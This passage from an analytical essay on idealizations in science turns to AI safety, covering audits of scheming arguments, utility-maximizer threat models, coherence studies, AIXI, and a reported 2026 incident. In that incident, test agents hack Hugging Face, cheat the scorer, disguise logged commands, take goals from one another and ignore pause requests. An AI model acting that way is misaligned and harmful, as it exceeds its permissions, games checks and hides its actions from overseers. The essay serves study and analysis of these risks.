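Jones objects to blaming idealizations at all. He thinks they limit what a claim is about and so cannot make it false. He quotes a physics textbook that says nobody has ever found an exception to Coulomb's law, even though the two metal balls do not obey it. He concludes that physicists do not mean the law to cover objects so close together that their size matters.

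An idealized claim can be false for reasons other than its idealizations. Jones imagines scientists who ignore the friction on a pendulum and also wrongly believe that momentum depends on temperature. Their equation implies that heating the pendulum changes its period, even if its length stays the same. Ignoring friction only restricts the equation to pendulums with very little friction. The equation is false because of the belief about temperature, which is a mistake rather than a simplification.

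This is close to Mäki's view that the claim behind an idealization is what can be wrong, and much of the disagreement is about words. Explorer 1's engineers needed to know that they could not rely on rigid-body theory, whether one calls the theory false of the satellite or inapplicable to it. A limit on a model's scope protects its users only if they know about it in advance. If scientists could redraw the limit after every failure, they could excuse almost any error. The limit and scale tests help find a model's scope, so they are useful even if Jones is right.

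Knuuttila and Morgan have further reasons to doubt that modellers can simply reverse an idealization. Factors that are each small enough to neglect may matter when they act together. Modellers also often start with a simple model, so they have no fuller description to return to. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight gave his "rational economic man" perfect knowledge and perfect foresight. To make this man more realistic, an economist would have to add some uncertainty about the future. Knight later described him as a slot machine with no intelligence, so the economist would also have to give him the ability to reason, which is far harder.

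The successful repairs in physics and engineering did not simply reverse an assumption either. Prandtl kept the frictionless theory outside his boundary layer, and Griffith kept the perfectly sharp crack. A modeller needs a better primitive to pass the replacement test, but does not have to restore every omitted detail. The objection still stands for human choices, because no proposed replacement for the rational chooser works in general.

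Knuuttila and Morgan also warn that a repair may work in only one place. Field experiments to reduce poverty often succeed at one site and do worse at another, and hospitals needed very different alert thresholds for the same sepsis model. Passing the replacement test in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a repair will work in another.

### Crude assumptions that work

Some very crude assumptions give good answers, and physicists can explain why. The ideal gas law works for an ordinary gas because the molecules are far apart. For nitrogen at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the van der Waals equation corrects the volume by about 0.16% and the pressure by about 0.23%, and the two corrections partly cancel. At 300 times that density, the equation gives a pressure about 23% higher than the ideal gas law does.

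The huge number of molecules also helps. In *Infinite Idealizations*, Norton explains that certain properties of a system settle to stable values when it has very many components, so an infinite limit gives almost the same values. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. If N molecules move independently, the number in a given volume typically varies by a fraction of about 1/√N, or about six parts in a trillion for this litre.

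A more surprising example occurs near a critical point, the temperature and pressure at which a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference between their densities is proportional to

(1 − T/T_c)^β.

Near the critical temperature, the density difference between a fluid's liquid and gas shrinks in proportion to the distance from that temperature raised to the power β. This exponent is about 0.33 for many different fluids, and the magnetization of some magnets disappears with the same exponent. The Ising model, a grid of arrows that can only point up or down, gives the right value, while the van der Waals equation gives 0.5. When the distance to the critical temperature halves, the density difference falls by about 20%, but the van der Waals equation implies 29%.

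Physicists call it universality when systems made of very different things behave alike on a large scale. Rice argues that this is often why a heavily distorted model can explain a real system. Physicists can explain universality near critical points with a method called the renormalization group. They replace small groups of molecules or arrows with averages, work out the rules for the averages, and repeat this at larger and larger scales. Most of the details stop affecting the rules, so different substances end up with the same ones. The few features that still matter, such as the number of dimensions, determine β.

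Rice thinks scientists may rely on universality even where nobody has explained it. Doing so is riskier, because without an explanation they have less reason to expect a new system to behave like the others.

Phase transitions such as boiling pass the limit test, even though a perfectly sharp transition in the mathematical theory requires infinitely many particles and a kettle holds a finite number. The function tanh(Nx), which rises from −1 to 1 as x passes through zero, illustrates why. It is a smooth curve for any finite N and becomes a step only in the limit. But with N = 10²³, it already reaches 0.995 at x = 3 × 10⁻²³, so no instrument could distinguish it from a step.

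Fletcher quotes the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, who holds that a weaker but still vivid version of such behaviour appears before the limit and is the physically real one. In Norton's terms, the infinite limit can be an approximation of a finite system without being an idealization of it. For Explorer 1, the frictionless limit is not even a good approximation of the final motion. In the limit test, the jump that matters is in something people can observe.

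### The problem of hindsight

Rescher (2012), in *How Modeling Can Go Wrong*, warns that people can often tell a helpful simplification from a harmful one only in hindsight. The well-known failures are also a biased sample, because they became well known after someone found the assumption responsible. Failures that nobody could explain rarely reach the textbooks, and neither do the many idealizations that never caused trouble. The four tests come from solved cases, so we should expect them to fit those cases. Nobody knows how often they would point to the wrong assumption in an unsolved one.

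Rescher also argues that the harm from oversimplification depends on what a model is for. In the mid-1950s he worked at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, on a war game about a Soviet attack on US retaliatory forces. The game required many unrealistic assumptions, but he considers it pardonable to overrate an enemy when preparing a defence. He calls oversimplification a fatal flaw when the aim is accurate prediction.

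### An audit of AI safety arguments

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the idealizations in a safety argument before anyone bases a decision on it. The paper borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for an idealization that is false but true enough to aid understanding for the purpose at hand.

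The reviewers break the argument into claims and evidence and look for steps that substitute one thing for another, such as a human employee for an AI system. They classify a substitution as a felicitous falsehood if its inaccuracy reveals something important that would otherwise be hard to see, and as a useful assumption if people accept it to reason further, whether or not it is true. Otherwise they record a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the argument.

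The team first imagined a robotics company that wanted to write its software with an AI agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. DeepMind had published an argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers do not share, because it lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. The team tested four idealizations from this argument, and none passed. Three had too little evidence: that AI stealth resembles human stealth, that situational awareness has exactly three components, and that harmful scheming always requires both abilities. The team had already dropped the fourth, that human oversight works as well on AI systems as on people.

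Barrett and colleagues also applied the method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with current techniques would wipe out humanity. This time all four idealizations passed, one with a reservation.

| Idealization | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability grows with computing power and data | Felicitous falsehood, with a possible defeater | True enough so far, but the trend may not continue all the way to superintelligence |
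| Nobody can inspect or list all the goals an AI system has learned | Felicitous falsehood | The necessary tools do not exist, and tests of behaviour are inadequate |
| AI systems trained with rewards have the goal of seeking power | Felicitous falsehood | Training rewards systems for achieving goals, and they learn that power helps |
| A powerful AI system with harmful goals hides them until it is confident of winning | Felicitous falsehood | Current systems show situational awareness, and revealing such goals early would be a disadvantage |

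These verdicts are the judgements of a small team. No replacement test supports them, because nobody has swapped one of these assumptions for a better one and found that the predictions improved. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. People can measure how far an idealization is from the truth when they can test the system directly. A superintelligence would be unlike any earlier system, so for now people can only argue about the idealizations.

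DeepMind's assumptions may have done worse partly because they concern a system that exists, Gemini 2.5. The reviewers could name specific ways the assumptions might fail, such as an agent acting faster than its overseers can respond. Such objections are harder to find when an assumption is about a system nobody has built.

Some of the four also fit the definition poorly. Barrett and colleagues define a felicitous falsehood as deliberately inaccurate, but Yudkowsky and Soares mean it literally when they say that nobody can inspect an AI system's goals. Their claim is therefore either true or an ordinary mistake.

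The audit does not include a limit test, but a version of one is possible even without a superintelligence. Suppose AI systems with harmful goals usually hide them, but each has a 10% chance of revealing them early. If 20 such systems act independently, the chance of at least one warning is 88%. If they are copies of one model and all behave alike, the chance is 10%. The book's conclusion could depend on how similar the systems are and whether people would act on a single warning.

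## AI modelled as a single agent with one fixed goal

Three of the four assumptions that passed the audit of Yudkowsky and Soares's book concern an AI system's goals. Many arguments about AI risk use a stronger idealization, in which a capable AI system is an expected-utility maximizer with one fixed ranking of outcomes, like the rational agent in economics. In the best-known illustration, the owner of a paperclip company tells such a system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it overthrows human governments and covers the Earth with factories.

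The main reason to expect AI systems to choose like a single agent with one fixed goal is that any agent that chooses differently can supposedly be exploited, so training and competition would tend to weed out other ways of choosing.

### Money pumps

The mathematical basis is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives its four conditions. The first two, completeness and transitivity, are the economists' requirements that an agent can compare any two options and that its preferences never form a cycle. The third, continuity, means that tiny changes in probability do not abruptly reverse the agent's preferences. The fourth, independence, means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it assigned every outcome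 a number, called its utility, and always chose the gamble with the highest average utility.

The theorem does not show that an agent has to meet the conditions. Money-pump arguments try to show this by describing how an agent that violates one of them would lose money. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses a circle of three preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers Athens to Berlin, Berlin to Copenhagen, and Copenhagen to Athens. She holds a ticket to Athens, and a dealer offers her three swaps:

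1. Athens for Copenhagen. She prefers Copenhagen, so she accepts.
2. Copenhagen for Berlin. She prefers Berlin, so she accepts.
3. Berlin for Athens, for a fee of £1. She prefers Athens, so she pays.

She now has her original ticket and £1 less, and the dealer can start again.

A traveller who knows all three offers in advance can avoid the loss. She sees that taking Berlin would leave her with Athens minus £1, which she likes less than Copenhagen, so she stops at Copenhagen. Gustafsson therefore requires that a money pump make the agent pay for something it could have kept for free, even when it knows the offers in advance. He argues that such pumps can support each of the conditions for maximizing expected utility.

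### Preferences with gaps

*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no theorem proves the claim these arguments rely on, that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk following a plan worse than another available one. The essay mainly disputes the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete.

Suppose the traveller cannot compare Athens with Berlin. She isn't indifferent between them, because adding a £1 voucher to the Athens ticket would not make her prefer it to Berlin. If she swaps Athens plus the voucher for Berlin, and then swaps Berlin for Athens alone, she has lost the £1 voucher without ever choosing something she liked less than the alternative. She can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up Athens plus the voucher, she refuses Athens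 alone and keeps Berlin. This rule never requires her to act against a preference. An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore avoid this kind of exploitation, as long as it remembers what it turned down.

The theorem also puts few limits on what an agent can want. Levine notes that an outcome can be a whole history of events, and a traveller who enjoys swapping tickets might think the trip round the circle worth £1. If any history can count as an outcome, every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else. The claim that an AI system will maximize expected utility then rules out no behaviour. To predict the paperclip factories, one also has to assume that the system has goals for the distant future and that no number of paperclips would satisfy them. A system whose only goal is to answer the current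 question can meet all four conditions.

### What dangerous behaviour requires

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists what an AI system would need in order to seek power in dangerous ways. It must be able to make plans, and those plans must drive its behaviour. It must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and consider plans that involve taking power. Part of its motivation must concern the results of its actions, over a period long enough to gain and use power. Taking power must also look better to it than its best alternative.

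The list does not include one fixed ranking of all outcomes. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system to steal $10 million. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how afraid she is of getting caught. She may still do it even if her aims in the rest of her life conflict with each other.

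The table separates some common predictions about AI systems by what they need.

| Prediction | What it needs |
|---|---|
| It never has enough resources | A goal with no upper limit |
| It protects its goal from change for years | The same goal throughout |
| It steals computing power to finish a task | A plan, and persistence until the theft succeeds |
| It hides a harmful act | An idea of how people would react, and persistence for as long as the secret matters |

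Persistence is a matter of degree. If an agent has a 1% chance of dropping its plan each day, it will complete a one-day plan 99% of the time, a thirty-day plan 74% of the time and a one-year plan less than 3% of the time. Slightly relaxing the assumption of a fixed goal, as in the limit test, therefore barely reduces the risk of a quick theft but nearly eliminates the risk of a year-long conspiracy, unless something such as written notes brings the agent back to its plan.

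The agent's power matters too. An AI system that could easily take over the world in any of many ways would have little reason to fear failure and could choose a way it did not object to. Carlsmith points out that even a mild interest in the result might then be enough to motivate a takeover, so inconsistent goals would offer little protection.

### The "hot mess" study

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned whether more intelligent systems pursue their goals more consistently. He asked five scientists to rank 60 living things, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains their behaviour. Within each category, the more intelligent entities tended to rank lower for coherence. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein admits that intelligent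 behaviour may look incoherent only because people don't understand it. A less coherent agent can also be more effective. If its ability grows tenfold while the share that serves a consistent aim falls from 80% to 40%, it still achieves five times as much.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced these opinions with measurements. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

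error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error,

where both totals cover all the questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

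For example, suppose a program scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails, and a model's programs pass 70% of the time. The average score is 0.7, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. These add up to an error of 0.30. Error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance, which is 0.21/0.30, or 70%. For multiple-choice questions, the team used a version of this split for probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

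The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. They answered multiple-choice questions about science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed problems in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they want to survive (Model-Written Evals).

The clearest finding was that, on every task, the models' errors were more incoherent where they reasoned longer, meaning they wrote more text to themselves before answering, or took more actions. Among attempts at the same GPQA or SWE-bench question, the longer ones were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a weaker, opposite effect. It improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

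The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although that trend was noisy. Critics pointed out that in the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size for four of five groups of questions.

The team also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the models learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. But the smaller models may have been biased because they were bad at the task rather than because they were pursuing a different goal.

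Averaging several attempts makes errors more coherent, because it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. If the squared bias is 0.02 and the variance is 0.08, error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is 80%. Averaging 16 attempts cuts the variance to 0.005 and error-incoherence to 20%. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

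Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the system to have. They imagine an AI system that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about bad goals that developers train into a system by mistake, and think such goals deserve relatively more attention.

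### Objections to the measure

Critics replied that error-incoherence is a ratio and doesn't measure how large the error is. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 pass-or-fail tasks many times. Model A always fails eight tasks and fails another four half the time. Model B fails one task one time in ten and always passes the rest.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
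| Model A | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 | 10% |
| Model B | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 | 90% |

Model B makes a hundredth as many errors, and its results vary less from one attempt to the next, yet its error-incoherence is nine times as high. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error-incoherence of 0. Hägele and colleagues say they want to know what the errors look like, not how often they occur. The ratio does measure this, but a high value does not show that a model is a mess in the ordinary sense.

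Longer reasoning is also a sign of a harder question, and both people and AI models tend to make more scattered mistakes on hard questions. The comparison between attempts at the same question only partly answers this objection, because for some questions a long argument can make several answers look plausible when a short one can support only one. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whoever made them, so the result may reflect the questions more than the models.

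The most serious objection for AI safety is that the experiments can't rule out deliberate deception. Error-incoherence can only be measured on tasks with known right answers, and a deceptive system would have good reason to get those right. If it answered every test question correctly while planning to sabotage a real project later, the plan would add nothing to its measured bias. The framework itself can account for deception, because a system that repeatedly caused the same unwanted outcome would have a high bias. Randomness also doesn't always mean that an agent lacks a goal, since a footballer who chooses a side at random for each penalty is still trying to score.

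The study is still weak evidence against a consistent wrong goal. A competent system with such a goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, like a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right when it was supposed to collect a coin. Most failures on long tasks were less consistent. But the models it tested date from the summer of 2025, and newer ones can handle much longer tasks. By May 2026, according to Levine, AI systems completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours.

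### Evidence from language models' preferences

Other researchers have tested more directly whether language models choose as the theorem requires. They count a model as preferring one outcome to another if it picks the first more often.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. Choosing at random would produce circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the figure was under 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. In open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome that had the highest utility for them more than 60% of the time.

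Some of these preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. It again valued the lives unequally on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one country, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral option.

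The neutral answers do not prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny valuing some lives more than others when asked directly, and it may have learned in training to avoid the question. But a forced choice is a poor way to find gaps in a model's preferences, because the model must answer even if it has no preference.

Khan and colleagues also found that five leading models changed their answers to opinion surveys when the options appeared in reverse order or when the models had to reply with a number instead of words. These changes were often larger than the typical difference between people's answers in different countries.

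Results from newer studies are also mixed. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models' scores for avoiding circular preferences ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000. But the models violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option should not change how a chooser weighs the other two.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. The models then compared every version with the same 30 other statements. As a version gets better, a model should never become less likely to choose it over the same statement. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met this standard. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%.

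In this test, larger models were not reliably more consistent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 54.1%. Reasoning raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, which shows that long reasoning does not make a model less consistent in every sense. The standard is strict because one small dip counts as a failure. Curves without dips still fitted the results closely.

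In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest that a model's choices come from a mixture of several rankings, each consistent on its own, rather than from a single ranking. Suppose a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It will then pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. As with the two neighbours buying bread and eggs, combining choices from consistent rankings can make them look inconsistent.

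One study tested seven open-weight models on moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven models violated this rule by more than chance would explain. A model can violate it without having any circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A), which helps to reconcile this result with that of Mazeika and colleagues.

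The mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, it took the equivalent of almost five rankings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices, but only one to describe Gemma 4 31B's. However, it also took about four to describe DeepSeek's comparisons of half-lives, which have nothing to do with values. The extra rankings may therefore partly reflect different ways of guessing.

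Even consistent preferences may not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to the choices of each of seven models. The rankings predicted the models' other choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know the outcome at stake preferred the text written for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

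The models could do better work, since texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. When the prize was harmful, the texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no prize, so the models did respond to some consequences. The experiment doesn't show how they would behave if they expected the prize to be real, but it is a good reason not to treat a ranking of outcomes as a list of goals.

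### Messy agents and tools without goals

Defenders of current threat models reply that the models no longer depend on a single neat goal. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, a dangerous system called Agent-4 has many conflicting drives, as people do, and cannot tell which are its real goals. It leaves most of that question for later and designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and removing threats. Agent-4 can do this without settling what it wants, because power would help with almost any goal.

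The scenario responds to the objection that the threat model requires a paperclip maximizer. It is not evidence that real systems with conflicting drives would behave this way, and it makes a separate idealization by treating everything Agent-4 does as the work of one agent. Researchers also disagree about whether current models care about anything beyond their instructions. Some note that models do not look for more tasks, although one would expect them to if they liked completing tasks. Others cite experiments in which following instructions could not fully explain a model's behavior.

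The opposite view, that an AI system is a tool and only its user has goals, is also an idealization. Levine thinks this view is right for calculators and compilers but less and less useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. They got that goal from another AI agent, not from a human.

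Carlsmith thinks people could get a lot of useful work from AI systems that do not plan far ahead or care about results in the wider world. But companies want AI systems that can run a business or spend a week on a coding project, so he expects systems that meet most of his conditions to become normal. He finds it much less clear whether such a system would gain from seizing power.

Either idealization can mislead a developer. If she assumes that every dangerous system is a perfect maximizer, she may conclude that a model is harmless because it makes muddled mistakes, even though it can follow a plan for long enough to steal data. She may also focus so much on patient scheming that she overlooks the risk of an agent wiping a database by accident. If she thinks of the system as a tool, she may blame any harm on bad instructions and never check whether the agent is working around good ones.

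## AI modelled as one agent separate from its surroundings

Most formal theories of rational agents also put the agent outside the world it acts on. The agent sends actions in and gets observations back, like someone playing a video game. The player can lose, but nothing in the game can injure the player or change how they think.

### AIXI

The best-known model of this kind is AIXI, an ideal of general intelligence that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. It does not know what world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have turned its past actions into the observations and rewards it received. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of

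2^(−ℓ).

Each extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. When two actions remain, the value of the first is

average of [r₁ + max over a₂ of (average of r₂)],

where a₂ is the second action, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that follow the two actions, and the averages use the weights. The "max" assumes that AIXI will still choose the best second action, whatever the first one does to it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, because nothing in its environment can overwrite the rule by which it acts.

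Suppose an AIXI-like robot has ten buttons and has learned which one gives it a point each hour. Over ten hours it will earn 10 points. It can get a bonus of 2 points by letting a hammer fall on its computer, but the damage would leave it pressing buttons at random, which earns an average of 1 point over the ten hours. An engineer would see that the hammer reduces the expected total from 10 points to 3, and would keep it away. The robot calculates its total as if it would still press the best button every hour after the damage, so it expects 12 points and lets the hammer fall.

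The buttons would still work after the blow, although AIXI can consider a program in which they stop working, and this would make it cautious. If the robot had recovered from an earlier, milder blow, its record would show wrong presses followed by no points, just as working buttons would produce, so it would have no reason to blame the hammer.

Giving the agent more information about itself does not solve this. *The Problem with AIXI* describes a hypothetical scanner that reports the state of the agent's own transistors. The agent could learn to predict those reports accurately without recognizing that serious damage to the transistors could stop it from choosing well. One AIXI specialist has replied that no learner, human or otherwise, can learn from an accident that it is fatal. That is true, but a person can learn from a concussion that blows to the head impair their judgement.

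AIXI also cannot exist in any of the worlds it considers, because those worlds are computable and no computer could run AIXI. If the real world contains a second AIXI, then the real world is not among the first one's hypotheses, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the usual proofs of AIXI's good performance no longer apply.

The boundary between an agent and its surroundings matters for AI safety because a common worry is that AI systems will resist being switched off. An agent that cannot represent its own destruction has no reason to prevent it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent that accounts for its own vulnerability will protect itself in ways its designers did not intend. AIXI is an ideal maximizer, but it is a poor model for studying this risk because it cannot represent its own destruction.

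### Agents inside their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes what a theory of agents inside their world would have to explain. Such an agent has no fixed input and output channels. It is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold an exact model of it. It can think about and improve itself, and would need a way to ensure that the improved version keeps its goals. It is made of parts that may work against each other.

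Even a simple choice becomes puzzling when an agent can study its own program. Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If it studies its program and becomes certain that it will take the $5, it can no longer calculate what would happen if it took the $10. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action, which is 0/0 when the action has probability zero.

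A program that reasons by logical proof can do worse. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each choice leads to, takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because logicians count any "if" statement with a false condition as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof then exists, and with enough time the program finds it and takes the $5.

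Language models do not choose by searching for such proofs, so this is more a gap in the theory than a fault to expect in products. People easily take the $10, but nobody has a general explanation of how they reason about choices they will not make.

Researchers have partly relaxed AIXI's separation from its environment. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau made the agent's code part of an environment that can read and rewrite it. Reflective AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter consider an excellent approach, can include agents like itself among its hypotheses, but it still needs unlimited computing power.

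Wyeth and Hutter also studied a version that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. They proved that it can fail to learn an environment in which each observation repeats its last action, if an adversary chooses the actions. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment. They do not know whether the version without rescaling would fail when it chooses its own actions.

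Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are another approach. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) explains that a frame divides the world into an agent and an environment while the agent remains part of the world. The modeller still has to decide where to divide the world, which is difficult for today's AI systems.

### The Hugging Face incident

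In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. One stuck agent left a request for help in a storage system that the agents shared, and others found it and answered.

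The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Most of those 700 were trying to find out how OpenAI's test was scored, because they predicted that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for such cheating, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

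Early descriptions of the Hugging Face hack attributed it to a single AI agent. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reported that "an autonomous agent" had escaped from a test. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called it a perfect example of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. That explanation fits the motive of many of the agents, but leaves out how they influenced each other.

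OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed. In one case, an agent recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized, and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

Most of the agents apparently joined the attack because it seemed useful for a goal they already had, so Levine's statement that another AI agent supplied the goal is too simple. METR believes that the search for a way into Hugging Face began with the agent that had started the message board. But AI tools also classified the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, based on their reasoning. They classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer, 25 as having an assignment from another agent or a share of the divided work, and 21 as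 wanting to help the others. The categories overlap, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

Other agents did put the group's aims ahead of their own. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their tasks, because the results might help others cheat.

Some of the agents also altered the software that carried out their commands, so that the record showed one command while another ran. METR found this in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, all in small tests. The boundary between these agents and their surroundings was therefore not fixed, unlike that of AIXI, whose inputs and outputs are part of its definition.

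### What counts as one AI

A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and every running copy uses the same weights. A copy can play different characters, depending on the text it has read. It also works through other software, which gives it instructions and tools. The table shows how the meaning of two ordinary phrases, applied to the July incident, depends on which of these someone calls "the AI".

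| "The AI" | "The AI's goal" | "The AI was shut down" |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | Pass its own test task | Its run ended |
| The weights | No particular task, but a tendency to cheat and persist when tasks are hard | Nobody can run any copy |
| A character | Whatever its role requires, such as leading a project | No copy plays the role any more |
| The model with its software | Whatever the instructions and tools lead it to do | The test program stopped, though the weights may run elsewhere |
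| The group of copies | Find a way to fool the scorer | The copies stopped, or lost contact with each other |

Whether the AI was shut down depends on which of these meanings is used. Early on 12 July, many runs ended at the same time, including those of all eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. If "the AI" means the copy that had led the attack, it had been shut down. But other agents carried on, and between 13 and 19 July agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

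An agent's role sometimes continued after its run ended. The agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a similar name. The newer agent took over the research and coordinated hundreds of other agents.

The group was also hard to stop. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared storage system a few days before the attack, it incidentally erased an earlier message board, but agents in the next round of tests had a new one by 8 July.

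After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal research model that had done most of the damage. METR analysed the transcripts using GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that had also taken part in the incident.

OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make the model more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the test. A statement about how dangerous the model is therefore needs to specify the instructions and software used with it.

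### Threat models without a single agent

Some researchers have built threat models around groups of AI systems from the start. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues consider the possibility that a network of narrower systems, by combining their skills, reaches general intelligence before any single system does. A company that tested each system separately would then miss it. The July agents were not specialists of this kind, but they divided the work, and METR thinks they achieved things that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

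*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways for groups of AI systems to fail. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may fight, and systems may cooperate when people need them not to. All three occurred in July. The agents colluded on the attack, got in the way of each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

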